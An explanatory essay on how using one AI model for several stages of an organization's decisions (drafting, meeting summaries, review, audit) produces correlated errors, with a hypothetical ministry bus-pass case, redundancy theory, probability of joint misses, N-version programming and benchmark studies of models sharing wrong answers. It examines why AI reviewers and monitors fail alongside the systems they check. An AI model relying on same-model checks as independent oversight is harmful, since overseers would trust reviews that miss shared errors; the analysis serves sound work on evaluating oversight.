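# Correlated AI errors across the stages of an organization's decisions

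## How organizations check their decisions, and what a shared AI model changes

Ministries, hospitals, banks and other large organizations rarely leave an important decision to one person. Someone gathers the facts, a colleague reviews the draft, a meeting discusses it, and an auditor may examine the file months later. A *decision pipeline* is the sequence of steps by which an organization turns information into a decision and a record of it. Each step is a *stage*, in which a person or an AI model does some work and passes the output to the next stage. Some stages are also *checks*, meaning they exist at least partly to catch earlier mistakes.

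Language models, the kind of AI behind products like ChatGPT, now do much of this drafting, summarizing and reviewing. When one model does several of these jobs, a later stage may share the weaknesses of an earlier one, leaving the organization with less protection than its procedures appear to provide. It is fairly hard to measure how much protection is lost.

### One error in one ministry

Suppose a transport ministry has to decide whether to give every job-seeker in the country a free bus pass. It has run a pilot in two districts, and an outside institute has written an eighty-page evaluation. Within six months, 31 of every 100 people with the pass found work, compared with 29 of every 100 similar people without it. So the pass seems to have helped about 2 people in 100.

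An official asks the ministry's AI model for a four-page briefing on the evaluation. Page two includes the sentence "The pass helped 31 in every 100 participants into work." Anyone who searches the evaluation will find that number, but it measures something other than the share of participants the pass helped into work.

Six officials meet to discuss the briefing. One asks what the 31 compares with, but nobody has the evaluation to hand. Someone promises to look it up, and the discussion moves on to funding. The same model then summarizes the meeting from a recording. In its summary, which leaves out the question, officials "noted the strong employment results and discussed funding options." The minister approves the pass. Six months later, the model uses the briefing and the meeting summary to write a report on how the ministry reached its decision. An auditor checks the 31 in the report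 against the briefing, where it matches, and finds no objection from the six officials in the meeting summary. The three documents agree because they all rely on the same misreading of one table.

Karl Hopkins, in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, describes much the same sequence, drawing on a career in British policing and investigations. Hopkins writes that once a summary is in the file, the next reviewer tends to start from it instead of going back to the source. The summary can mislead without containing a false statement, simply by smoothing over a hesitation. This is a practitioner's judgment, without measurements, but it fits the bus-pass meeting well, where losing one awkward question did as much damage as the wrong number.

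The wrong number could have reached the auditor by other routes, though, and the file would look almost identical.

In the story as told, later stages repeated the error. The model used the briefing to write the report and copied the wrong figure from it. This is a *propagated error*, a mistake at one stage that later stages take as given. Any human or AI writer who trusted the briefing would have done the same.

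Now suppose the ministry's rules require the report's writer to start from the evaluation. The model rereads the eighty pages, comes to the same table, and again mistakes a raw outcome for an effect, for the same reason as before. The report and the briefing still agree, even though the report took nothing from the briefing.

Or suppose the ministry gives the briefing and the evaluation to a fresh session of the same model and asks it to look for mistakes. The reviewer matches the 31 in the sentence to the 31 in the table and accepts the sentence as plausible. Someone trained in program evaluation would have noticed that the comparison group was missing. The reviewer misses this because it is the same model that wrote the sentence and has the same blind spot.

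The fresh mistake and the failed review are both *correlated errors*, meaning errors that two stages make, or miss, on the same cases more often than their separate error rates would predict. Here the model is their *common cause*. An error can propagate without a common cause, as long as the later stage trusts the earlier one's output.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If every stage must return to the source, nobody will copy the 31 from the briefing, but a model that misreads the table each time will still misread it. A model from another developer might read the table correctly, but only if the ministry gives it the table. If it has only the briefing, it will copy the 31 too. Telling the reviewer to be stricter may catch careless slips, but it doesn't supply a concept that the reviewer fails to apply. The best check in the pipeline was arguably the official who asked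 the question, but she needed a summary that kept her question in it.

### What the older checks took for granted

Long before AI, organizations had several defenses against errors that pass from one stage of a decision to the next. A second signature on a payment or contract makes another person answerable for it, on the assumption that this person reads it before signing. Separating drafting from review brings in someone who did not make the drafter's assumptions and has no pride invested in the draft. A right to dissent lets a specialist object and, ideally, have the objection recorded. An audit comes late and from outside, and auditors traditionally work backward from the ledger to the invoice. Audits are therefore the defense most directly aimed at propagated errors, but they depend on the invoice still existing and the auditor asking for it.

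Much of the checking is less formal. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, an early 2025 paper from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes how senior officials and ministers typically question policy makers about how they reached a conclusion, partly as quality control and partly to bring out the trade-offs. The paper also lists AI tools that British officials already had. Redbox summarized policy documents for more than 1,000 users, Consult grouped responses to public consultations, and Parlex helped plan the passage of bills through Parliament. A minister could also use a tool like Redbox to learn about a topic without waiting for an official. The Institute for Government expects better-informed ministers to challenge their officials more constructively, but worries that they may also pick up superficial talking points. An official might also draft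 advice with the same tool the minister uses to prepare questions, which would make the questioning a less independent check than it appears.

The rules in these older arrangements set how many people must review a decision and how senior they must be. None of them required anyone to ask whether the checkers were independent of each other. Two people already had at least some independence because their memories and careers differed.

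### Conclusions travel, evidence stays behind

Organization theory can explain the bus-pass error without blaming sloppiness about sources. March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958, reissued 1993) introduced the term *uncertainty absorption* for drawing inferences from a body of evidence and passing on the inferences instead of the evidence. The book is a founding text of the field, with more than 29,000 citations according to *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, 2019).

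Organizations cannot do without summaries. A ministry would serve little purpose if the minister had to read every evaluation in full. *Organizational Information Systems*, a review of how messages move through organizations, describes summarizing as a way to gain efficiency by shortening a message while faithfully reproducing its meaning. It covers distortion separately, under message modification, and attributes it to the motives or cognitive limits of the sender or receiver. Much of this distortion is unconscious. But a faithful summary and a distorted one look alike to the receiver.

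Doubt is especially likely to go unreported. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* reports that experts are often reluctant to state how unsure they are, some because they think an explicit figure would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Decision-makers then have to guess how strong the evidence is. Even if the briefing's author had been a cautious statistician who privately thought "2 in 100, and it could easily be zero", the minister might not have learned that it could be zero.

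In March and Simon's account, the receiver can test whether a message is consistent with itself and with other messages, but mostly has to rely on confidence in the source and knowledge of the source's biases. An experienced permanent secretary knows that the infrastructure division always underestimates costs, so she adds a fifth to its estimates. A shared model most directly damages this ability to correct for bias. The model that writes the ministry's report can't correct for the biases of the briefing's author if it has the same biases and doesn't recognize them as biases. A shared model also weakens the consistency test. The auditor applied that test and was reassured, because documents with one origin are consistent with each other whether or not they are true.

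### The case for duplication, and how it backfires

The classic argument for redundant checks comes from the political scientist Martin Landau. His *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) opens with a plane that developed a rudder problem in flight. The pilot landed safely and later explained that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau observed that airliners are reliable because they are very redundant. He argued that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" would have no way to detect error, whereas reformers of public administration had usually treated overlapping offices as waste. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a blog post on defense procurement, contains the passage and a warning that if managers streamline too early for the sake of economy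 and control, "the economy will be false and the control a ritual."

The warning applies to a ministry that replaces three offices with three sessions of one model. The organization chart still includes drafting, minutes and reporting. But in the rudder story, the aircraft's other features must work when the rudder fails. If the three sessions fail together, having three of them adds overhead but little protection.

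The political scientist Scott Sagan took up that weakness in the argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), published when experts were urging Congress to put more guards around American nuclear plants after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sagan argued that more guards could reduce security in three ways. *Common-mode error* occurs when one cause makes several safeguards fail, or when an added safeguard introduces something that makes them all fail. Each new guard, for instance, might be working for the thieves. *Social shirking* occurs when guards become less diligent because each counts on the others. *Overcompensation* occurs when people take larger risks because they feel safer. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), an essay written in response, supported the warning and added a fourth reason.

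All three problems apply to the bus pass example. The shared model is a common mode. A human auditor who relaxes because an AI has already reviewed the report is shirking in Sagan's sense. A ministry would be overcompensating if it cut the time for a decision from six weeks to one because it had added automated checks. It could end up worse off even if the checks worked as designed.

The importance of each mechanism is less settled. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation of a generic system can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how often it operates in a real ministry. In the game-theoretic model of *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003), duplicate agencies choose how much effort to make and may want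 different policies from the politician who set them up. Earlier work had taken the agencies' behavior as given. Adding a check therefore changes how hard the existing checkers work, and a calculation that assumes their effort stays constant will tend to overstate the benefit of the new check.

### What copies of a model share

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behavior comes from its *weights*, typically billions of numbers, which the developer sets by training. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. Further training on examples and ratings of good responses makes the model a usable assistant. The weights then ordinarily stay fixed until the developer releases a new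 version, so every conversation with the same version uses the same weights.

A page or so of instructions and the documents a session receives therefore determine whether it is a drafter or an auditor. They change the output, sometimes a lot. There is also some randomness in how a model picks its words, so two sessions with identical instructions can differ, and a slip in one may not recur in the other. But the sessions share any tendency to misread that comes from the model's weights. If training left the model with a tendency to treat "31 percent of participants found work" as a statement about what the program achieved, both the drafter and the auditor have that tendency.

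This doesn't make failure certain, because spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding it, for models as for people. A model asked directly "Is there a comparison group?" might well catch a missing one that the same model overlooked when asked to "Summarize this evaluation." Shared weights are a reason to expect correlated errors, but the strength of the correlation has to be measured.

Sharing also extends beyond exact copies to models in the same family. A *model family* is a set of models from one developer that share training data, a base model or training methods. A ministry that drafts with a developer's large model and reviews with its small, cheap one is using a single family. Last year's version of a model and this year's usually belong to the same family too. The ministry may also use one family without knowing it, because software companies sell products with different names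 that run on the same underlying model.

### The human baseline

It would be unfair to compare checks that use a shared AI model with a perfectly independent panel of experts, because no ministry has ever had one. Human colleagues share schooling, professional habits, prejudices and a boss. The Institute for Government argues that officials also make mistakes and show biases, and that checking a model's work is similar to checking another official's.

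The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how far human checks can fail together. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the shuttle 81.9 seconds after launch. Worried engineers asked for high-resolution images from military satellites. As the sociologist Diane Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited*, managers turned the request down because they had concluded, without adequate data, that the strike would require some tile repairs after landing but posed no danger in flight. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died. Foam had struck on every previous mission, and NASA had repeatedly classed it as an acceptable risk without a proper hazard analysis. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), board member Sally Ride, who had also helped investigate the 1986 Challenger disaster, heard "echoes" of it. In *The Role of Middle Managers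 in Animating and Guiding Organizational Interpretation*, Beck and Plowman (2009) use the case to argue that organizations make sense of events in stages, and that cognitive biases and hierarchy affect every stage.

NASA had plenty of reviewers, but many of them had drawn the same wrong lesson from a long run of safe landings. Their errors had a common cause, even without AI. Some engineers still saw the problem despite the institution's strong shared assumption, but NASA mishandled their request. If one model fills every role in a pipeline, it's not obvious where a similar worry would come from. However, a model has no career to protect and doesn't skim the later pages of a report because it is the end of the week.

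A shared model's check is best compared with the check the organization actually had before. One measure is the *miss rate*, the share of errors reaching a check that it fails to catch. Suppose the model misses seven in ten errors like the bus-pass figure. Little has changed if the ministry's human reviewers used to miss six in ten, but if they missed only two, the ministry has lost most of its protection. These numbers are made up, and organizations probably have few real ones. Hopkins points out that when a reviewer quietly fixes a mistake, the correction usually leaves no trace, so the file looks the same whether the tool is reliable or careful people are fixing its errors. The same is true of human drafters. Many documents would otherwise get no review at all, because human review costs too much. For those, even a check whose errors are highly correlated with the drafter's might catch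 something, as long as nobody becomes less careful because of it.

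## The probability theory of checks that fail together

The value of a second check depends on how often it catches errors that the first check missed. Suppose a report goes out wrong whenever the draft contains an error and two checks in a row both miss it. The chain rule of probability then gives

P(wrong report) = P(wrong draft) × P(first check misses the error) × P(second check misses it, given that the first did).

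If 10% of drafts are wrong and each of two checks misses 20% of the errors that reach it, the chance that a draft is wrong and passes both checks is 10% × 20% × 20% = 0.4%, or one draft in 250. If both checks share the drafter's blind spots and each misses 80% of the errors that reach it, the chance rises to 10% × 80% × 80% = 6.4%, or about one draft in 16.

The rule holds whether or not the checks are independent. People go wrong in choosing the numbers to put into it. A ministry might test a reviewing model by planting wrong totals and misspelled names in old briefings, and find that it misses 20% of them. But the errors in drafts by the same model will be mistakes like the bus-pass figure, with few misspelled names, so the ministry needs the miss rate for that kind of mistake. For the second check, it needs the miss rate for the errors that remain after the first check has removed the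 easy ones. Suppose the two checks share blind spots with each other but not with the drafter. If the first misses 20% of errors and the second misses 80% of what is left, 1.6% of reports go out wrong, four times what the ministry would expect if it used 20% for both checks.

### Measuring the overlap

A *co-failure* occurs when two stages fail on the same case. The *phi coefficient* (φ), the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, is a common measure of how strongly two stages' failures are associated. It is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when the two stages always fail on the same cases.

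Call the two checks' miss rates q₁ and q₂. If the checks were independent, both would miss an error with probability q₁q₂. The covariance of the two outcomes is the amount by which the true joint probability exceeds that product, and φ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which for yes-or-no outcomes are √(q₁(1−q₁)) and √(q₂(1−q₂)). Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = q₁q₂ + φ√(q₁(1−q₁)q₂(1−q₂)).

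If each check misses 10% of errors, the share that both miss is 1% plus φ times 9%. At φ = 0, that share is 1%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average φ of 0.39 among nine AI judges, and at that value both checks miss 4.5% of errors. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured a φ of 0.916 between two instances of one model. At that value both checks miss 9.2% of errors, so the second catches only about 8 of every 100 errors that got past the first.

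When two checks differ in quality, φ can look moderate even if the weaker check is worthless as a backstop. Suppose one check misses 10% of errors and the other misses 30%. Their failures can't coincide perfectly because one fails three times as often, so φ can't exceed about 0.51. At that maximum, the weaker check misses every error that the better one misses. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that φ and similar statistics can reverse the apparent order of two conditions when the agents in them fail at different rates. The share of the first check's misses that the second also misses is easier to interpret, and it is the number used in the chain rule.

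### What follows when nobody has measured it

An organization that knows only the separate miss rates can still put limits on the joint one. Both checks can't miss more often than the better check does alone, and they must overlap to the extent that their miss rates add up to more than 100%:

max(0, q₁ + q₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(q₁, q₂).

The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds limit how often two checks can both miss an error, under any dependence between them. If each check misses 10% of errors, the share missed by both can be anywhere from 0, where the second check catches everything the first misses, to 10%, where it catches nothing the first misses.

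Similar bounds apply to a pipeline in which all m stages must be right. The chance that they all are is at most the reliability of the worst stage, and at least the sum of the reliabilities minus (m − 1). If four stages are each right 90% of the time, the chance that all four are right is between 60% and 90%. At 75% each, the range is 0 to 75%, which is too wide to be of much use. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the lower bound is zero whenever average reliability falls below 1 − 1/m.

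The usual shortcut is to multiply the success rates of the stages, so four stages that are each right 90% of the time would all be right in 0.9⁴, or 66%, of cases. If the stages tend to fail on the same cases, this estimate is generally too low, because the failures are concentrated in fewer cases. With two checks, an error gets through only if both miss it, and multiplying their miss rates underestimates how often that happens if they tend to miss the same errors. Multiplying therefore makes redundant checks look safer than they are when they share a model.

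Bhardwaj and colleagues propose running the stages together, recording which combinations of stages fail together, and computing the lowest reliability consistent with the record. On data from a four-stage pipeline, measuring fourteen joint quantities instead of ten raised this minimum from about 25% to 41%. They also prove that fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence instead can give worse results with more data, because the margin of error shrinks around a wrong value.

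### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of the independence assumption comes from software engineering. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output wins. The idea dates from 1978, and people have taken it up again now that language models have made programs cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Early proponents expected programmers who never spoke to each other to write programs that failed on different inputs.

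Knight and Leveson tested this in an experiment they first presented in 1985 and published in a journal in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed faults that the programs had in common. Finally, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

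Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on about 7 cases in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases. They actually did so on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, as many as eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults came from simple misunderstandings. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the common faults appeared at both universities. The students gave "surprisingly similar" answers when asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble.

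Having several versions still helped. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that majority-of-three systems built from the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some trios did worse than some single programs. Knight and Leveson later gave the average failure rate of the trios as 0.00004, which is more than thirty times the rate of about 0.000001 expected if the programs had failed independently.

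The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and three former students objected that the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-language study, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, since two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the six-language study had tested whether failures were independent. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, with one of their critics on the team, had tested this and confirmed their result. This account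 is Knight and Leveson's, but their statistical objection is sound.

They concluded only that independence failed for this one problem, not that the method was useless. They also conceded that students wrote the programs and that the longest was only about a thousand lines.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. Even modest reliability targets take a lot of testing. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses requires about 4,600 uses without a failure. A ministry that produces 200 briefings a year would need 23 years without a failure to reach that number.

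### Cases that are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown that programmers who never spoke to each other can make the same mistakes even if they have nothing in common but the problem they are solving.

Imagine a large population of possible checkers, and let θ(x) be the share of them who would miss the error in case x. Littlewood and colleagues call this the difficulty of the case. Now pick two checkers at random, with no contact between them. On case x, each misses the error with probability θ(x), so both miss it with probability θ(x)². Over all cases, the joint miss rate is therefore the average of θ². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which gives

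P(both miss) = (average θ)² + variance of θ.

Multiplying the miss rates gives the square of the average miss rate but leaves out the variance across cases. Variance is never negative, so unless every case is equally hard, the product is lower than the true chance that both checks miss.

Suppose two checkers each miss 55% of the errors in the hardest tenth of cases and 5% in the rest. Each has an overall miss rate of 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss the same error 1% of the time. The actual rate is 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or 3.25%. Hard cases make up a tenth of all cases but 55% of those the first checker misses, so the second checker misses 32.5% of the errors the first one missed. The correlation (φ) between their misses is 0.25, although neither checker influences the other.

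The gap can be far larger when failures are rare and concentrated. In a small worked example by Littlewood and colleagues, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of uses. Multiplying that rate by itself gives a 0.0034% chance that two such programs both fail, but the actual rate is 0.37%, about a hundred times as high.

Eckhardt and Lee had human programmers in mind. For repeated sessions of one language model, θ(x) is the chance that a fresh session misses error x, and its variance is probably larger. People differ in what they find hard, which keeps θ away from the extremes, while sessions of one model with the same instructions differ only by chance. In the limiting case, the model misses certain errors every time and catches the others every time. Then θ is always 0 or 1, so θ² equals θ, and further sessions catch no error that the first one missed.

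Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes something close to this limit in ordinary software. A program that compared two satellite catalogues computed seven counts by two routes, with different query languages and data structures, and was set to signal an error if the results disagreed. The two routes agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong. The worst was 932 instead of 220 because both routes imported the same mistaken list of status codes, so comparing their results could not reveal the error.

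### Checks with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee drew both checkers from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let them come from two, with methods chosen to differ. Method A then has its own difficulty θ_A(x) and method B has θ_B(x), and the joint miss rate becomes

P(both miss) = (average θ_A) × (average θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

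A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If A tends to be strong where B is weak, the pair lets through fewer errors than independent checks would. In a variant of the earlier example, A misses 55% of errors in one tenth of cases, B misses 55% in a different tenth, and each misses 5% in all its other cases. Each still misses 10% overall, but together they let through only 0.75%, compared with 1% for independent checks.

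*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied this to successive checks on a single piece of work, which resemble a decision pipeline much more closely than voting programs do. Its data came from students who looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway-signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 tested how it behaved. One fault escaped 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers, and another escaped 78% of the readers and 28% of the testers.

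From these miss rates the researchers calculated how many faults would survive two checks:

| Checks applied | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading twice, by different people | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Testing twice, by different people | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| Reading once and testing once | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Reading once and testing once, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In the second program, the mixed pair did better than it would have if the two methods failed independently. In the first, it did slightly worse than that benchmark, but still better than using either method twice, even though testing was the weaker method. Sixteen planted faults are a small sample, and nobody ran the double checks. Still, it seems reasonable to try a different method before repeating the same one.

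A different checker can still leave more errors than a second use of the same one if it misses enough on its own. In the hard-tenth example, using the same checker twice leaves 3.25% of errors. Following the first check, which misses 10%, with a completely independent checker who misses 40% leaves 10% × 40% = 4%. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They thought it more plausible that deliberately different methods would still fail together somewhat, but less than two uses of one method.

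### Panels, votes and averages

Some organizations have several judges assess the same document and take a vote. The theoretical case for this goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows. With three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. With nine, it is right 90% of the time.

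This no longer holds when judges are wrong more often than right on hard cases. Suppose each judge is wrong on 55% of a hard tenth of cases and on 5% of the rest. One judge is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three 6.4% and a majority of five 6.0%. Adding more judges then raises the error rate, to 6.1% with seven and about 8.4% with 101. The rate approaches 10% as the panel grows, because a big enough panel is almost certain to get the whole hard tenth wrong. Eckhardt and Lee give similar examples, including one in which voting is worse than relying on a single program.

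For numerical estimates there is an exact result, which Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1995 for groups of neural networks. If a group averages its members' estimates, then

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance of the members' estimates from the group's average. It follows from algebra alone. Say the bus pass really helped 2 people in 100 and three analysts estimate 1, 3 and 5. Their squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, which average 3.67. Their average estimate is 3, and their squared distances from it average 2.67. The group's squared error is the difference, 1. If three sessions of one model all answer 31, each has a squared error of 841. The diversity is zero and the group's squared error is 841 too. Diversity isn't free, however, since an organization that adds bad estimators for variety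 raises the members' average error as well.

The *effective number of independent judges* puts correlation on a more intuitive scale. It is the number of fully independent judges who would carry as much information as a given correlated group. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging k independent quantities divides their variance by k. If each pair has a positive correlation φ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ, so the k quantities are equivalent to only k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. As k grows, this effective number approaches 1/φ and can't exceed it.

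| φ | Both of two checks miss (10% miss rates) | Effective number of nine judges | Most that any panel can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.916 | 9.2% | 1.08 | 1.09 |

The formula works best when all pairs of judges are about equally correlated. Kohli checked the result for the nine AI judges with a method that doesn't assume this, and got 2.16, compared with 2.18 from the formula. The formula describes averages, so it doesn't show whether the panel's remaining errors are harmless ones scattered across many documents or all concern missing comparison groups.

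### A vote is different from a chain of checks

Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of errors. If they work in series and any one of them can stop a document, an error gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.1% of the time. If they decide by majority vote, an error gets through when at least two miss it, which happens 2.8% of the time. However, the series raises more false alarms. If each check also wrongly flags 10% of sound documents, the series stops 27% of them and the majority vote stops 2.8%.

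In the 1980s the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off for organizations that approve or reject projects. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares a *hierarchy*, in which two levels must both approve, with a *polyarchy*, in which either of two reviewers may approve alone. If a reviewer approves a given kind of project with probability p, the hierarchy approves it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). If reviewers approve 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, the hierarchy approves 64% of the good and 4% of the bad, while the polyarchy approves 96% and 36%. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* gives the general result that polyarchies accept more bad projects and hierarchies reject more good ones. Committees fall in between, and *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) adds that requiring a larger majority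 reduces wrong approvals but also increases wrong rejections.

These formulas treat the reviewers' mistakes as independent. If both reviewers always reach the same verdict, the hierarchy and the polyarchy both approve 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, just as one reviewer would. If the correlation between their verdicts (φ) is 0.39 for both kinds of project, the hierarchy approves 10% of bad projects instead of 4%, and 70% of good ones instead of 64%. Rejecting fewer good projects is a small benefit, but it may matter little to a ministry that added the second level to stop bad ones.

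The arrangement matters most when one checker differs from the others. Suppose two identical copies of a model miss the same 10% of errors, and a human expert independently misses 30%. In series, 10% × 30% = 3% of errors get through. In a majority vote, the full 10% get through, because the copies outvote the expert on every error they miss. A lone objector like the official at the bus-pass meeting would lose a vote, but she is valuable in a series if her objection reaches someone who can stop the document.

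Stages in a series also read each other's work, which voters need not do, so errors can pass from one stage to the next. These propagated errors raise φ, and the arithmetic is the same as for shared blind spots.

### Small leans that add up

So far, every error has been something a check could catch or miss. But a stage can also shift a document slightly, for instance by making the evidence sound a little stronger than in the previous version. Each shift may be too small for anyone to call a mistake.

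Suppose four stages each restate how likely the bus pass is to work, starting from 50%. If each stage leans the same way by 2 percentage points, the leans add up to 8 points and the minister reads 58%. If the stages instead make independent random changes with a typical size (standard deviation) of 2 points, the changes partly cancel. Their variances add, so the typical total is √4 × 2 = 4 points, in either direction. Over k stages, a shared lean grows in proportion to k, while independent noise grows in proportion to √k. With sixteen stages, the shared lean would total 32 points and the noise would typically total 8. Partly correlated noise falls between these cases. For example, with a correlation of 0.39 between stages, the typical total over four stages is about 6 points.

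Adding the shifts together assumes that each stage moves the result further from where the last one left it. A model that pulls every text towards one fixed tone would instead cause most of the shift on the first pass. Averaging separate estimates from four sessions would cut independent noise from 2 points to 1, but would leave a shared bias of 2 points unchanged. If the shifts do add up, reviewers who compare each version only with the one before it would see a change of 2 points each time. They would have to compare the last version with the first to see the full 8.

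## How often different AI models make the same mistake

To estimate how many of one model's errors a second model would miss, an organization needs to know how often both models are wrong on the same case. Most measurements of this come from exam questions, because they have answer keys, thousands of them are public, and many models have answered the same ones.

### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a shared set of questions. One covers 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most of them with ten options. The other covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options, in subjects from astronomy to jurisprudence. For every pair of models, Kim and colleagues looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose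 the same wrong answer. They left out the other questions because two good models agree most of the time just by being correct.

If two models both got a four-option question wrong and picked their wrong answers at random, they would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the questions with more options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. A few pairs agreed almost every time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. An organization that drafted with one and reviewed with the other would have got the same mistakes from both, at least on these questions.

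A third dataset is closer to office work. Twenty models scored how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions (1,800 pairs), and Kim and colleagues scored 450 of the pairs by hand. They defined a model's error as the gap between its score and the human one. For two models from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation must come from mistakes in the human scores, because if the person scored a résumé two points too low, every model that scored it correctly appears to be two points too high.

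More recent models also share wrong answers. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper gives neither a formula nor a chance baseline for it. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong answer, a question failed by two models guessing among the three wrong options would average 67%, and a question failed by only one model would score 100%. Agreement could then be much closer to chance than it appears when 87% is compared with one third, the probability that two guessing models choose the same wrong option.

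*FinGREAT* (2026) tested how well models classify financial passages. Two of the strongest models of autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each failed on 35 of 483 passages, and 27 of those passages were the same. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared two or three failures. When one model failed, the other also failed in 77% of cases, and the correlation between their failures (φ) was about 0.75. The overlap might come from training data, the models' behavior or ambiguous passages, and the data don't separate these causes.

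### Allowing for chance

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similarity measure that uses every question and accounts for how confident the models are. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability. For each question, the measure multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. The sum is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. The average of these sums over all the questions is the *observed agreement*.

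Next comes the agreement to expect from two unrelated models that are equally good. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and let n be the number of options. Then

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. The similarity is the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

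similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Two models that are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions should agree on 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 52% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Unrelated models score 0, and a negative score means two models agree less often than chance would predict.

The formula treats all wrong options as equally attractive, but exam writers deliberately choose tempting ones. If nearly everyone who fails a question picks B, two unrelated models will agree on B more often than the formula predicts, so they will look similar. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also object that the measure counts agreement on right answers, whereas a backup matters only when something fails.

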